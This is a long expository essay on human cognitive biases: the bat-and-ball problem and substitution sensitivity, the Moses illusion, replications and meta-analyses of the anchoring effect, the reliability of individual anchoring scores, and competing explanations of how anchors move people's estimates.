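Psychologists use the bat-and-ball problem to study whether people notice that they have answered an easier question, because anyone can check an answer to it in seconds. Someone who judges a colonoscopy by its worst and last moments has no simple way to check that judgement. In the problem, someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The task is to work out the price of the ball.

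Most people say 10 cents. But a bat that costs $1 more than a 10-cent ball costs $1.10, which makes the total $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, and:

*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10

So 2*x* is 0.10, the ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

People could arrive at 10 cents in two ways. They could read "costs $1 more than the ball" as "costs $1", which leaves 10 cents for the ball. Or they could subtract one amount from the other by reflex, without deciding what the bat costs. The misreading is a clear case of substitution, because the person correctly answers an easier question. The reflexive subtraction is closer to using the wrong method. *Precise/not precise (PNP)*, which sets out a model of judgement, argues that people mindlessly do the wrong calculation, since otherwise most of them would not give exactly the same answer. But the misreading would also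 lead everyone to exactly 10 cents.

In a 2023 paper, Andrew Meyer and Shane Frederick looked for the source of the error. They reported 59 studies, most of them on this problem, with 72,310 participants. The cognitive scientist Nick Byrd wrote in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that one of their experiments suggested that most people subtract. He thought that tracing people's reasoning as they work would give firmer evidence.

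Kahneman and Frederick had used the problem in their 2002 chapter. It bears on their third condition for attribute substitution, that the person fails to catch the substitution. But a person could fail to catch it and still be partly aware of it. They might ignore a vague doubt, or check the answer and wrongly approve it.

### Confidence with and without the trap

De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, tested whether people have any such doubt. They gave 248 undergraduates the standard problem and a version without the trap, in which a magazine and a banana together cost $2.90 and the magazine costs $2. In this version, the easy question is the actual question. After each answer, the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100 per cent. Students who are unaware that they are substituting should be equally confident in both answers.

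Only 21 per cent of the students solved the standard problem, and nearly all the others gave the answer that substitution predicts. On the easy version, which had no trap, 98 per cent were correct. The students who gave the predicted wrong answer were less confident in it than in their answer to the easy version, so they seem to have had some sense that something was wrong.

In *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Machalani, Gallant and colleagues repeated the experiment with 264 students at McGill University and found the same drop in confidence. In both studies, the average drop was about half the standard deviation of the individual changes. The success rate on the standard problem did not replicate, as 50 per cent of the McGill students solved it. Machalani and colleagues suggested that some had met similar questions before, for instance when preparing for graduate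 admission tests.

People also have less confidence when they break the conjunction rule, as most people do with the Linda problem. *Biased but in Doubt* reports an experiment in which 147 people solved conjunction problems with and without a misleading description. On the misleading problems, 24 per cent were correct and confidence was about 10 percentage points lower than on the others. The pattern was similar among people who got the misleading problems wrong.

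People could lose confidence in their answer to the standard problem without suspecting that 10 cents in particular is wrong. The standard problem has an extra relation to keep track of, and people may feel less sure of anything that looks harder. Szollosi, Bago and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the determinants of confidence in the bat-and-ball problem*, found that people's confidence depended on how difficult they thought the problem was and whether they had tried to verify their answer.

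*Second-guess* (2019) reports that people who answered 10 cents did not know the right answer but realized that it must be smaller. This suggests that their doubt was more specific than a general feeling of difficulty, which would not indicate the direction of their error. However, asking for a second guess may itself lead people to look for a mistake they had not noticed.

People who give the wrong answer usually doubt it only slightly. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Mata (2023) studied Frederick's three-question test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. In each of two experiments, German students were as confident in their wrong answers to this test as in their correct answers to general-knowledge questions. In a third experiment, confidence in wrong answers to tricky problems averaged 6.27 on a scale from 1 to 9. A fourth experiment, which used a wider range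 of problems, found lower confidence in wrong answers to tricky versions than in correct answers to straightforward ones. But lower confidence can still be high, and people who realised they were wrong would presumably have given low ratings.

### Warnings, hints and the right answer

If people answer 10 cents because they don't stop to check, a warning should help. Meyer and Frederick tried warnings first, then gave people increasing help. The table gives the results as reported in *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), a post on an economics blog.

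| Help | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A warning, such as "Be careful! Many people miss this problem" | 3,219 | Correct answers changed by between −9 and +17 percentage points |
| A hint that 10 cents is not the answer | 7,766 | Correct answers rose by 16 to 23 percentage points |
| A request to consider the correct answer | 2,002 | 31 per cent correct, more than double the rate without the request |
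| An instruction to enter the correct answer | 1,001 | 77 per cent correct |

The warning quoted in the table raised the proportion of correct answers from 13 to 23 per cent. In three of the eight hint experiments, people saw the hint only after they had answered, and could then revise their answer. Meyer and Frederick called people "careless" if they changed their answer to the right one, and "hopeless" if they still could not or would not work it out.

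"Hopeless" may be too harsh. In the last two versions the prices were 100 times higher, so the correct entry was 5, for $5. Someone who is told that the answer is $5 and still doesn't enter 5 is probably not reading carefully or not trying. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) raises the possibility that some respondents were joking and says it would have been better to pay for correct answers, but doubts that this explains the results. The numbers support that doubt. Even if 23 per cent of people typically ignore instructions, as the share who failed to enter 5 might suggest, another 46 per cent apparently read the request to consider $5 and still got the problem wrong.

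A proper check of the original problem tests both the sum of the prices and the difference between them. $1.00 and $0.10 add up to $1.10, as they should, but they differ by 90 cents instead of $1. Meyer and Frederick found that many people kept their answer even when confronted with simple arithmetic that contradicted it. Some said that $1.00 and $0.10 differ by $1.00. Meyer and Frederick did not think these people really believed this, and compared them to people who rationalise a faulty answer to a logic puzzle instead of changing it.

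Meyer and Frederick proposed that people check their answer, but only approximately. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs 90 cents more, which is close enough to $1 to pass. This predicts that people will catch the error more often when the wrong answer gives a difference further from the one stated. Suppose the total is still $1.10 but the bat costs only 60 cents more than the ball. Subtraction now gives 50 cents for the ball and leaves 60 cents for the bat, a difference of 10 cents instead of 60. The right answer is 25 cents. When Meyer and Frederick reduced the price difference in this way, people took longer to answer, and the proportion who solved the problem rose from 14 to 57 per cent.

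Approximate checking explains this large effect well. But the effect could also arise earlier, if the wrong answer comes to mind less readily when the total no longer splits so neatly into a dollar and 10 cents. Either way, most people can evidently do the arithmetic when the numbers are less misleading.

### Correct first answers

In the traditional account, people who solve the problem first think of 10 cents and then correct themselves. To test this, psychologists ask people to answer twice. People give the first answer within a few seconds while remembering a pattern of dots or crosses, which leaves them little time or attention for deliberate reasoning. They then see the problem again and can take as long as they like.

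Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, used this method in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. Many of the participants whose final answer was correct had already given it under pressure. Bago and De Neys concluded that these participants had deliberated to verify a correct intuition rather than to correct a wrong one. Most participants, however, get the problem wrong both times.

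In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys found that cognitive capacity correlated .44 with giving a correct first answer and .22 with correcting a wrong one. So people with more capacity may have better intuitions, although they may just be quick enough to do some deliberate arithmetic before the deadline.

The source of a correct intuition also matters. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem without telling them whether their answers were right. In one version, a building's residents have 340 cats and dogs in total, with 300 more dogs than cats. People had five seconds to choose a first answer from four options.

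Thirty-eight of the 62 gave mostly wrong answers throughout, even with unlimited time. Ten started out wrong but worked out the solution, always before the twentieth problem. The other 14 gave a correct final answer to the first problem and mostly stayed correct, but only five of them also gave correct initial answers from the start. For most of those who succeeded, solving one or two problems by deliberation was enough to make their initial answers correct from then on.

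Counting intuitive answers can understate the role of deliberation. Someone who works out the first problem slowly and then answers the other 49 immediately contributes one corrected answer and 49 intuitive ones, even though those 49 depend on having deliberated over the first. Some people may also have worked out the solution before the experiment. At the end, 26 of the 62 participants said they had seen the bat-and-ball problem before, though Raoelison and De Neys reached the same conclusions when they excluded those who also knew its answer.

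Meyer and Frederick were not convinced that most correct answers are intuitive. According to Byrd, neither side denies that people sometimes answer correctly without reflection, but they disagree about how often this happens and how people do it. When Byrd had people reason aloud, about 20 to 80 per cent of correct answers came without reflection, depending on the problem, with the bat-and-ball problem at the higher end. The people who answered correctly without reflection might have been solving the equation quickly or using some simpler rule.

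De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, concluded more broadly that psychologists should stop assuming some answers are available only through deliberation. That seems right for this problem, whichever side is right about the numbers. People who answer correctly may never have made a substitution, so a correct answer doesn't prove that they caught one.

### Moses and the Ark

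People can make a similar mistake without any arithmetic. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say two, although in the biblical story Noah took them. They answer a question about Noah without noticing that they were asked about Moses. The question tests for the same failure to notice, though this is not attribute substitution in the strict sense, because people do not judge one property by another.

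*Moses illusions, fast and slow* (Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys, 2025) used the two-answer method to study this illusion. In the first experiment, 100 Americans answered 20 trivia questions, half of which contained a false detail of this kind. Each question had four options, including that the question could not be answered in that form.

| Answers to questions with a false detail | Share (%) |
|---|---|
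| Wrong both times | 62.9 |
| Correct both times | 19.2 |
| Wrong first, then correct | 16.7 |
| Correct first, then wrong | 1.2 |

A little over half of the correct final answers had therefore been correct from the start. Few of those early correct answers were guesses. If people had been guessing, they would have chosen the plainly wrong option, such as "three" for the Ark, about as often as the correct one, but they chose the wrong option only about 4 per cent of the time and the correct one 20 per cent of the time.

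Across three experiments, people who missed the false detail were again less confident than when they answered an ordinary question, even in their hurried first answers. So the drop in confidence is not limited to arithmetic. The accuracy of first answers also tended to depend on how closely the false name was related to the true one. Moses and Noah are both male leaders in the Bible, and earlier studies had found that people are much less likely to be fooled if the question names Nixon. This resembles Meyer and Frederick's approximate check, in which people accept 90 cents because it is close enough to a dollar.

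The experiment probably made the illusion easier to avoid than it is in conversation. The instructions told participants that some questions were impossible to answer, and participants could say so on every question. Even with that help and unlimited time, they got nearly two-thirds of the distorted questions wrong.

### What follows for the third condition

The third condition holds if it means only that the person does not correct the substitution. The stronger claim, that people have no idea anything is wrong, does not fit the drop in confidence. A failure to check does not explain every error either, because some people do check and accept an answer that is nearly right.

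If people knew how to solve the problem and were merely careless, telling them to be careful should have worked much better than it did. Explaining the problem is more effective. In a preliminary study reported in *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021), 104 people tried the original problem and then read a short explanation, which pointed out that a 10-cent ball would bring the total to $1.20. The proportion of correct answers rose from 21 per cent on the original to 68 per cent on a similar problem about a banana and an apple.

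After a second explanation, they had 6.5 seconds to read and answer a third problem. Of the 89 who responded in time, 54 per cent were correct, compared with 25 per cent of the same people on the original problem. This study had no untrained group, but Boissin and colleagues then ran two experiments that included one, each with 99 people. After training, most participants gave the correct answer straight away, despite time pressure and a memory task, so they had not simply become better at catching the substitution. A follow-up found that the improvement lasted at least two months.

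## The wheel of fortune: how large the anchoring effect is

Anchoring experiments usually give people a number from outside the problem, whereas the tempting number in the bat-and-ball problem comes from the problem itself. In the most famous anchoring experiment, the number came from a wheel of fortune. Tversky and Kahneman described it in their 1974 article. They asked people to estimate percentages, such as the share of United Nations members that were African countries, and for each question they spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100. Participants first said whether the number on the wheel was higher or lower than the true percentage, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from that number. For the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 per cent among people who got 10 and 45 per cent among people who got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

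According to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*, Tversky and Kahneman rigged the wheel to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants thought the number was random and so had no reason to treat it as evidence, which means the rigging doesn't weaken the experiment. The instruction to move up or down from the number is more of a problem because it told people where to start, and some of the difference in their estimates may come from following it. In later experiments, participants typically just compare the answer with the number and then give an estimate.

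Tversky and Kahneman also tested anchoring without supplying an anchor. They gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Few people can finish the multiplication that quickly, so the students presumably did the first steps and guessed the rest. The first three numbers multiply to 336 in descending order and to 6 in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 in the descending group and 512 in the ascending group, and the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman had predicted that the descending group would guess higher and that both groups would guess too low.

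They also used anchoring to explain why people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red (with each marble put back before the next draw) to betting on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48 per cent of the time and the second 50 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people start from 90 per cent and do not adjust down far enough. The same mistake would make people overestimate a plan's chance of success. A project with ten independent steps, each 95 per cent likely to succeed, has only a 60 per cent chance of succeeding.

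They explained overconfidence in a similar way. When people give a range that they are 98 per cent sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it about 30 per cent of the time, perhaps because people start from their best guess and move too little in either direction. Anchoring is a plausible explanation for both errors, but the errors are weaker evidence for anchoring than the wheel experiment is, because nobody assigned the starting numbers at random.

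### The anchoring index

A difference of 20 percentage points on one question is hard to compare with a difference of 1,200 miles on another. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed the anchoring index to put such results on a common scale. For the wheel, the gap between the medians divided by the gap between the anchors gives:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 = 0.36

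The medians were therefore about a third as far apart as the anchors. If everyone had repeated the number on the wheel, the index would have been 1.

Jacowitz and Kahneman also wanted anchors that were comparably extreme across questions. They had a calibration group estimate each quantity without an anchor, then set the low anchor at the 15th percentile of those estimates and the high anchor at the 85th. The LessWrong post *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* reports that the study involved 156 Berkeley students and 15 quantities. For one quantity, the median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 after the low anchor and 1,500 after the high one. The calibration group shows that both anchors influenced the estimates, which a comparison between the two anchored groups could not have shown.

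Only 15 per cent of the calibration group gave estimates above the high anchor, so about 15 per cent of the anchored group should say that the true value is higher than the anchor. Jacowitz and Kahneman found that this first judgement was also biased towards the anchor. People had apparently begun to take the number seriously before they gave an estimate.

The index depends on which anchors the experimenter chooses. If a wheel that stopped at 95 had also led to a median estimate of 45, the index would have been 20 / 85, or 0.24, even though the estimates would have been the same.

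### Thirty-six samples

The first large multi-site replication was part of the first Many Labs project. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) retested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States. For anchoring, they used four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions. The table combines their effect sizes with the average estimates compiled from the project's data in the LessWrong post. The index here uses averages instead of medians.

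| Quantity | Low and high anchors | Average after low anchor | Average after high anchor | Index | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 0.47 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 0.52 | 2.23 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 0.25 | 1.17 |

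All four effects were statistically significant in all 36 samples. Their size varied from sample to sample, most of all for Chicago. Klein and colleagues suggested that this was because participants in some samples knew more about the quantities. Whether people took part online or in a laboratory made little difference.

These effects are enormous by the standards of psychology, and larger than the average *d* of 0.93 that Klein and colleagues calculated for the original experiment. But the two groups' estimates were closer together than in 1995. The original medians for Chicago were 600,000 and 5.05 million, an anchoring index of 0.93, compared with 0.41 in the replication. The LessWrong post points out that *d* can rise while the difference between groups falls, because *d* also depends on how widely the answers spread. It adds that the original *d* was calculated differently, as an average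 across all 15 questions.

The replication also changed the procedure, which probably narrowed the spread. Jacowitz and Kahneman had asked whether each quantity was greater or less than the anchor. Klein and colleagues instead told people the answer to that question, for example that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants. This is real information, so someone who would have guessed 150,000 ought to raise their estimate.

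As a rough calculation, suppose people's guesses follow a bell curve, the anchors are at the 15th and 85th percentiles, and anyone whose guess is ruled out by the hint guesses again within the remaining range. The two groups would then differ by a *d* of about 0.7 without any anchoring. All four observed effects were well above that, so the hint is unlikely to explain everything, although guesses about populations and birth rates do not really follow a bell curve. Many Labs is strong evidence that numbers like these move people's estimates, but its effect sizes include some movement that is not bias.

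### Fifty years of experiments

The most comprehensive estimate comes from Schley and Weingarten's (2026) meta-analysis in *Management Science*, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*. They collected 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared high anchors with low ones. The average *g* was 0.825, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. At that size, a person picked at random from the high-anchor group has about a 72 per cent chance of giving a higher estimate than one picked from the low-anchor group.

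The narrow interval describes only the average, which is a poor guide to the effect of any particular anchor. About 94 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between the experiments rather than chance. If a typical experiment had 100 participants, the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.8, and roughly two-thirds of them would lie between 0 and 1.6.

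Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the effect remained large after they accounted for it. An earlier version of their analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, described the reduction as small. Such corrections are less reliable when results vary so much, as the dispute over ease of recall showed, but other evidence also suggests that the anchoring effect is large. Many Labs reported its results for every sample, whatever they were. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41 studies with open data, some of them unpublished. Their average effect was 0.70, and there was no sign of reporting bias in the wider collection they came from.

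Schley and Weingarten also identified conditions under which the effect was smaller or absent.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| People see the number but never compare it with the quantity (incidental anchoring) | A number in the corner of the page |
| The anchor is from another dimension | A length shown before people estimate a weight |
| The anchor is random | A spin of a wheel |
| People have an incentive to be accurate | A payment for good estimates |
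| Researchers try to counteract the bias | A warning about anchors |
| The anchor comes with a direction | A statement that the true value is higher |

Most of these comparisons are between experiments that may also differ in other ways. The evidence that incentives have an effect is particularly doubtful. Payment made no difference in 1974. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied such conditions directly and reports small or null effects for both incentives and directional information.

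The case against incidental anchors is stronger. A commenter on the LessWrong post cites a 2008 paper that reported effects from numbers people merely happened to see, and a much larger replication of one of its studies that found none. Replication Index asked whether incidental anchoring belongs with classic anchoring or with extrasensory perception. In *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* (2023), Bornmann and Ganser describe an earlier survey of theirs in which scientists rated papers they had cited. Some of the scientists first had to type in a numerical access code, which had no detectable effect on their ratings. But these scientists had no reason to think about the code after entering it, so Bornmann and Ganser planned a follow-up in which people would first say whether their rating was higher or lower than the code.

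The classic wheel is therefore a weaker example of anchoring than some others. Its number was visibly random, which tends to weaken the effect, and its index of 0.36 is well below the 0.93 for Chicago in 1995. The wheel became famous because it seemed to show that even an uninformative number can influence people, but this claim is less secure than the general claim that anchors influence people. It has some informal support. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post, the statistician Andrew Gelman repeated the exercise with students, giving each a sheet that said a computer had chosen their number at random. He reported that the answers generally differed in the predicted direction.

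### Who is easily anchored?

The same average effect can come from very different behaviour. If a wheel experiment produced an anchoring index of 0.36 from average estimates, everyone might have moved 36 per cent of the way to the anchor, or 36 per cent of people might have repeated the anchor while the rest ignored it.

Psychologists have tried to measure how susceptible each person is to anchoring, usually by how close their estimates are to the anchors, and have linked the scores to intelligence, narcissism and other traits. Such a score is useful only if it is reliable, meaning that people who stay close to the anchor on one question tend to do so on others. Röseler and colleagues found little such consistency in the 41 studies, which had 9,825 participants in total. The average correlation between people's scores on different questions was about .13, and it was low for all four ways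 of calculating the score.

Asking more questions can make up for a weak correlation, because random errors tend to cancel out. If the .13 reflected real differences in susceptibility, about 16 questions would be enough to reach a reliability of .7, a common minimum on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (perfect consistency). *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores* (Weber and Röseler, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 17 usable questions on subjects from polar bears to sugar in cola. The anchors shifted estimates on 14 of them, even though the 78 participants had read an explanation of anchoring and a request to resist it. Of the four susceptibility scores tested, the most reliable reached only .15 and the other three had no reliability. The sample was small, but a true reliability of .7 is still implausible given these results.

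The correlation of .13 may have been misleadingly high because some of the more consistent scores in earlier studies seem to have measured a general tendency to guess high or low, not susceptibility to anchors. Suppose the true answers to two questions are 10 and 50, and everyone sees anchors of 20 and 100. A person who tends to guess high might say 15 and 75 with or without the anchors, and a person who tends to guess low might say 8 and 40. The first person will look more susceptible on both questions, though the anchors influenced neither person. Röseler and colleagues found that consistent scores were usually also strongly correlated with how high people's estimates were in general. They recommended giving each person a mixture of high and low anchors, as Weber and Röseler did.

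Even with that precaution, a person answers each question only once. Someone who says a river is 4,400 kilometres long after an anchor of 6,000 might have said 3,000 without it, or might have said 4,400 anyway. Random assignment evens out such differences between large groups, so experiments can measure the average effect well, but not the effect on one person. There may also be no stable trait to measure, either because anchors affect everyone to a similar degree or because a person's susceptibility changes from moment to moment.

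People's scores are more consistent when they first give their own estimate and then revise it after seeing someone else's. Röseler and colleagues left out studies that used this procedure because the first estimate acts as a second anchor. The score then reflects how much weight people give to advice compared with their own opinion.

Claims about who is more easily anchored are therefore weakly supported. If an anchoring score has a reliability of .15 and a personality test has one of .8, a true correlation of .3 between the two traits will appear as about .10. A study would need more than 700 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation that small, but the median sample in the 41 studies was 151, so it is unsurprising that the findings conflict. One well-known result linked anchoring to how much people enjoy thinking, but Röseler and colleagues report that it failed to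 replicate. They also cite meta-analyses in which the average relationship with cognitive ability, self-control and the main personality traits was zero. Those averages do not prove that everyone is equally susceptible, because a real difference could easily go undetected with scores this noisy.

Researchers can still compare groups, such as experts and beginners, without scoring individuals. They can randomly assign high and low anchors within each group, then compare how far apart the two anchors push the average estimates in each. Knowledge of the particular question does seem to matter. *50 Years of Anchoring* reports smaller effects when people have more knowledge, and in Many Labs the effect was smallest for the distance between two famous cities and largest for the number of babies born in a day, which few people have any idea about.

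## Vodka, Gandhi and giraffes: why an anchor moves an estimate

People who know little about a quantity are the easiest to anchor, but that does not explain how an anchor moves their estimates. They may adjust from the anchor but stop too soon, recall facts that fit it, or take it as a hint. The anchor may also change how large other numbers seem. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have looked for situations where their predictions differ.

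### Starting at the anchor and stopping too soon

Few people know the freezing point of vodka, but many know that water freezes at 0°C and that vodka freezes at a lower temperature. They can start at 0°C and move down until they reach a temperature that seems plausible. The psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich used questions like this to study self-generated anchors, which people think of for themselves and know to be wrong. They also asked when George Washington was elected president, which Americans can estimate by starting from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence.

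On this account, people test whether a value seems plausible and keep adjusting it until one passes. Suppose someone thinks vodka could freeze anywhere between −20 and −40°C. They will stop at about −20 if they start at 0, and at about −40 if they start at −60. Either way, they stop at the edge of the plausible range nearest the anchor and miss the actual freezing point, which is about −27°C.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned the loop into a formula. After *t* seconds, a person has moved this far from the anchor:

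adjustment = (*t* ÷ pause, rounded down) × strength, if *t* < number × pause

adjustment = number × strength, if *t* ≥ number × pause

Strength is the size of each step, pause is the time each step takes, and number is how many steps the person takes before stopping. Someone who starts at 0°C, moves down 5 degrees every 2 seconds and stops after four steps will be at −10°C after 5 seconds and will stop at −20°C after 8. Interrupting them at 5 seconds should therefore leave their answer closer to the anchor, but interrupting them at 10 seconds should make no difference.

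Real steps may not be equal. When people in a simulated price negotiation reported every step, their steps became smaller as they went on. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes that people also stop early because they dislike extreme adjustments. On that view, someone might find −27°C plausible but still avoid it because it seems too far from 0.

At first, the evidence for adjustment was limited to anchors that people generated themselves. In *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), people who explained how they had reached their answers mentioned adjusting only from these self-generated anchors. *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004) reports further evidence that people do not adjust from uncertain values that someone else supplies. If people were adjusting with effort from an anchor the experimenter had given them, offering them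 money for accuracy should have moved their estimates further from it, but often it did not.

Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found a flaw in that reasoning. People who are asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 2,000 miles may not know which way to adjust. If they try harder, they may move further from 2,000, or they may decide they have gone too far and move back. Trying harder could therefore leave the average distance from the anchor unchanged even though everyone was adjusting. When people knew the right direction, incentives did move their estimates further from the anchor, whether they had come up with it themselves or the experimenter had supplied it. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, they concluded that the distinction between the two kinds of anchor is not fundamental.

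Other evidence that adjustment takes effort has held up less well. Epley and Gilovich reported that people adjusted more from their own anchors when they were able and willing to think harder. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one failed replication of this work and one with mixed results. The mixed one, which consisted of three studies with 657 people, found that anchoring itself was robust, but that its strength did not depend on a warning, a memory task or how much people enjoy thinking, for either kind of anchor.

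Adjustment also does not easily explain the effect of plausible anchors. In a study of house prices, anchors between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced estimates for a house listed at $74,900. Someone who finds $65,900 plausible has no reason to start adjusting, so they should often repeat it. But people rarely repeat an anchor. In Grau and Bohner (2014), *Anchoring Revisited*, 106 students answered 25 questions with fairly moderate anchors, and only 3 of their 2,650 estimates equalled the anchor. The wording may be partly responsible, because asking whether something is higher or lower than a number implies that the number is wrong.

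### Recalling facts that fit the anchor

Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility, for plausible anchors. To compare a river's length with an anchor, people imagine that the river is that long and look for facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind more easily when they estimate its length. Someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles might picture the United States from north to south, while someone given 200 miles need only picture Louisiana.

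If this is right, an anchor should matter less when the facts it brings to mind are irrelevant to the estimate. Strack and Mussweiler tested this with 32 people at the University of Würzburg. Some compared the height of the Brandenburg Gate with 25 or 150 metres and then estimated its height. Others compared its width with one of those figures before estimating its height. Further versions started with the height or used Cologne Cathedral. When both questions were about the same dimension, the high and low anchors produced estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.24 when the dimension changed. If the number had merely stuck in people's minds, changing the dimension should not have mattered. But each condition had only eight people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

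The best-known example from the same paper is the question of whether Mahatma Gandhi died before or after the age of 140. It is a poor illustration of selective accessibility, though writers often use it as one, because people can answer it without knowing anything about Gandhi, as long as they know that nobody lives that long. When Grau and Bohner asked 45 people for Gandhi's age at death without an anchor, the average answer was 73 and the standard deviation was 13, so 140 is more than five standard deviations above the average.

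Strack and Mussweiler themselves suggested that people adjust from such implausible anchors to the edge of the plausible range. Their theory applies better to a question such as whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 80, which might bring to mind a frail old man. In their third experiment, people took longer to make an estimate after an implausible anchor than after a plausible one. The theory predicts this delay if comparing Gandhi's age with the implausible anchor had not already led people to recall useful facts.

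Eric Johnson and Gretchen Chapman developed a similar account, in which an anchor draws attention to the features it shares with the thing being judged. In 2000, Mussweiler and Strack reported further support for their own theory. After comparing a high anchor with the average price of a car, people were quicker to recognise words associated with luxury cars.

Newer tests have mostly gone against the theory. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments using an earlier test that they considered a signature of selective accessibility, and a fifth using another method. They found no evidence for the theory in any of them. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* identifies the original study. Harris and colleagues also argued that the theoretical basis of some earlier tests was shaky. If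 they are right, the original support for selective accessibility is weaker, but failing one of those tests doesn't refute it either.

The psychologist Štěpán Bahník tested the theory more directly in *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021). After people had compared something with an anchor, Bahník asked them to name an example from the same category. If the theory is right, someone who has just compared the price of a car with a high anchor should tend to name an expensive car. The examples were not biased towards the anchors. People whose examples had higher values did give higher estimates, so they may well have used the examples that came to mind, but the anchor did not seem to determine which ones did.

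The best evidence still in the theory's favour is Bahník and Strack's (2016) *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*. They asked people whether the average annual temperature in New York was higher or lower than 102°F, or than −4°F, and then asked them to estimate the average temperature there in winter or summer. According to the theory, the high anchor should make people think of hot days. This should raise estimates for winter but not for summer, because people estimating a summer temperature think of hot days anyway. The low anchor should lower only the estimates for summer.

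| Estimate (°F) | No anchor | After 102°F | After −4°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 29.5 | 35.1 | 30.4 |
| Summer | 82.7 | 81.5 | 78.4 |

Each group had about 100 people, and only the two predicted shifts were statistically significant. If people adjusted from the anchor, 102°F should have raised both estimates. But 102 is much closer to a typical summer temperature than to a typical winter one, so its effect on summer estimates might have been too small to detect. Bahník and Strack tested this by asking another group to compare 102°F with the *summer* temperature. That group's summer estimates averaged 85.5°F, compared with 82.4°F after the question about annual temperature and 82.2°F without an anchor, so the anchor was far enough away to have an effect.

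This is hard to explain unless what people recall plays some role. But the theory also predicts that a relevant idea, such as heaviness, will influence estimates even without a number, and Onuki, Honda and Ueda (2021) did not find this in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*. They asked Japanese participants to estimate the average weight of Czechs. Comparing Czechs with "a very heavy person" or "a very light person" made no difference, and neither did reading the number 150 or 25 on its own. Anchoring appeared only when the words and number were combined, as in "a very heavy person 150 (kg)". With roughly 30 people in each group, the researchers could have missed modest effects of the words or the numbers alone.

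### Using the numbers differently

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed in 2012 that an anchor can change people's answers without changing what they believe about the thing they are judging. In their account, called scale distortion, the anchor changes how large other numbers seem. Someone who has just estimated that a raccoon weighs 20 pounds may feel that 1,000 pounds is enormous. When asked a giraffe's weight, they then choose a smaller number than they otherwise would, say 700, although they picture the same giraffe.

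Selective accessibility can't easily explain this, because facts about raccoons are little help in judging giraffes. *Variations on anchoring* reports that judging a wolf first has the same effect, but only if people give both answers on the same scale. Frederick and Mochon found that the anchor had to be a number, since comparing the target with another object did not shift the estimate. In a study of prices, an anchor influenced estimates for a camera about equally whether people had first compared the anchor with the price of a camera or of a satellite navigation device.

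If a number distorts the scale only briefly, thinking about other numbers on the same scale should remove its effect. Bahník (2021), in *Anchoring without scale distortion*, tested this with 512 people in Prague. A display like a slot machine generated a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether an object's size, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, was larger or smaller than that many metres. They did this for 13 objects before estimating any of the sizes, so 12 other questions in metres came between each anchor and its estimate.

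The anchors still worked, and moving from the lowest to the highest raised the estimate by an average of 234 metres (margin of error 173 to 294). The anchor for the preceding object had no detectable effect. Bahník concluded that scale distortion is not the main cause of ordinary anchoring, though it may explain why one estimate affects the next, as with the raccoon and the giraffe.

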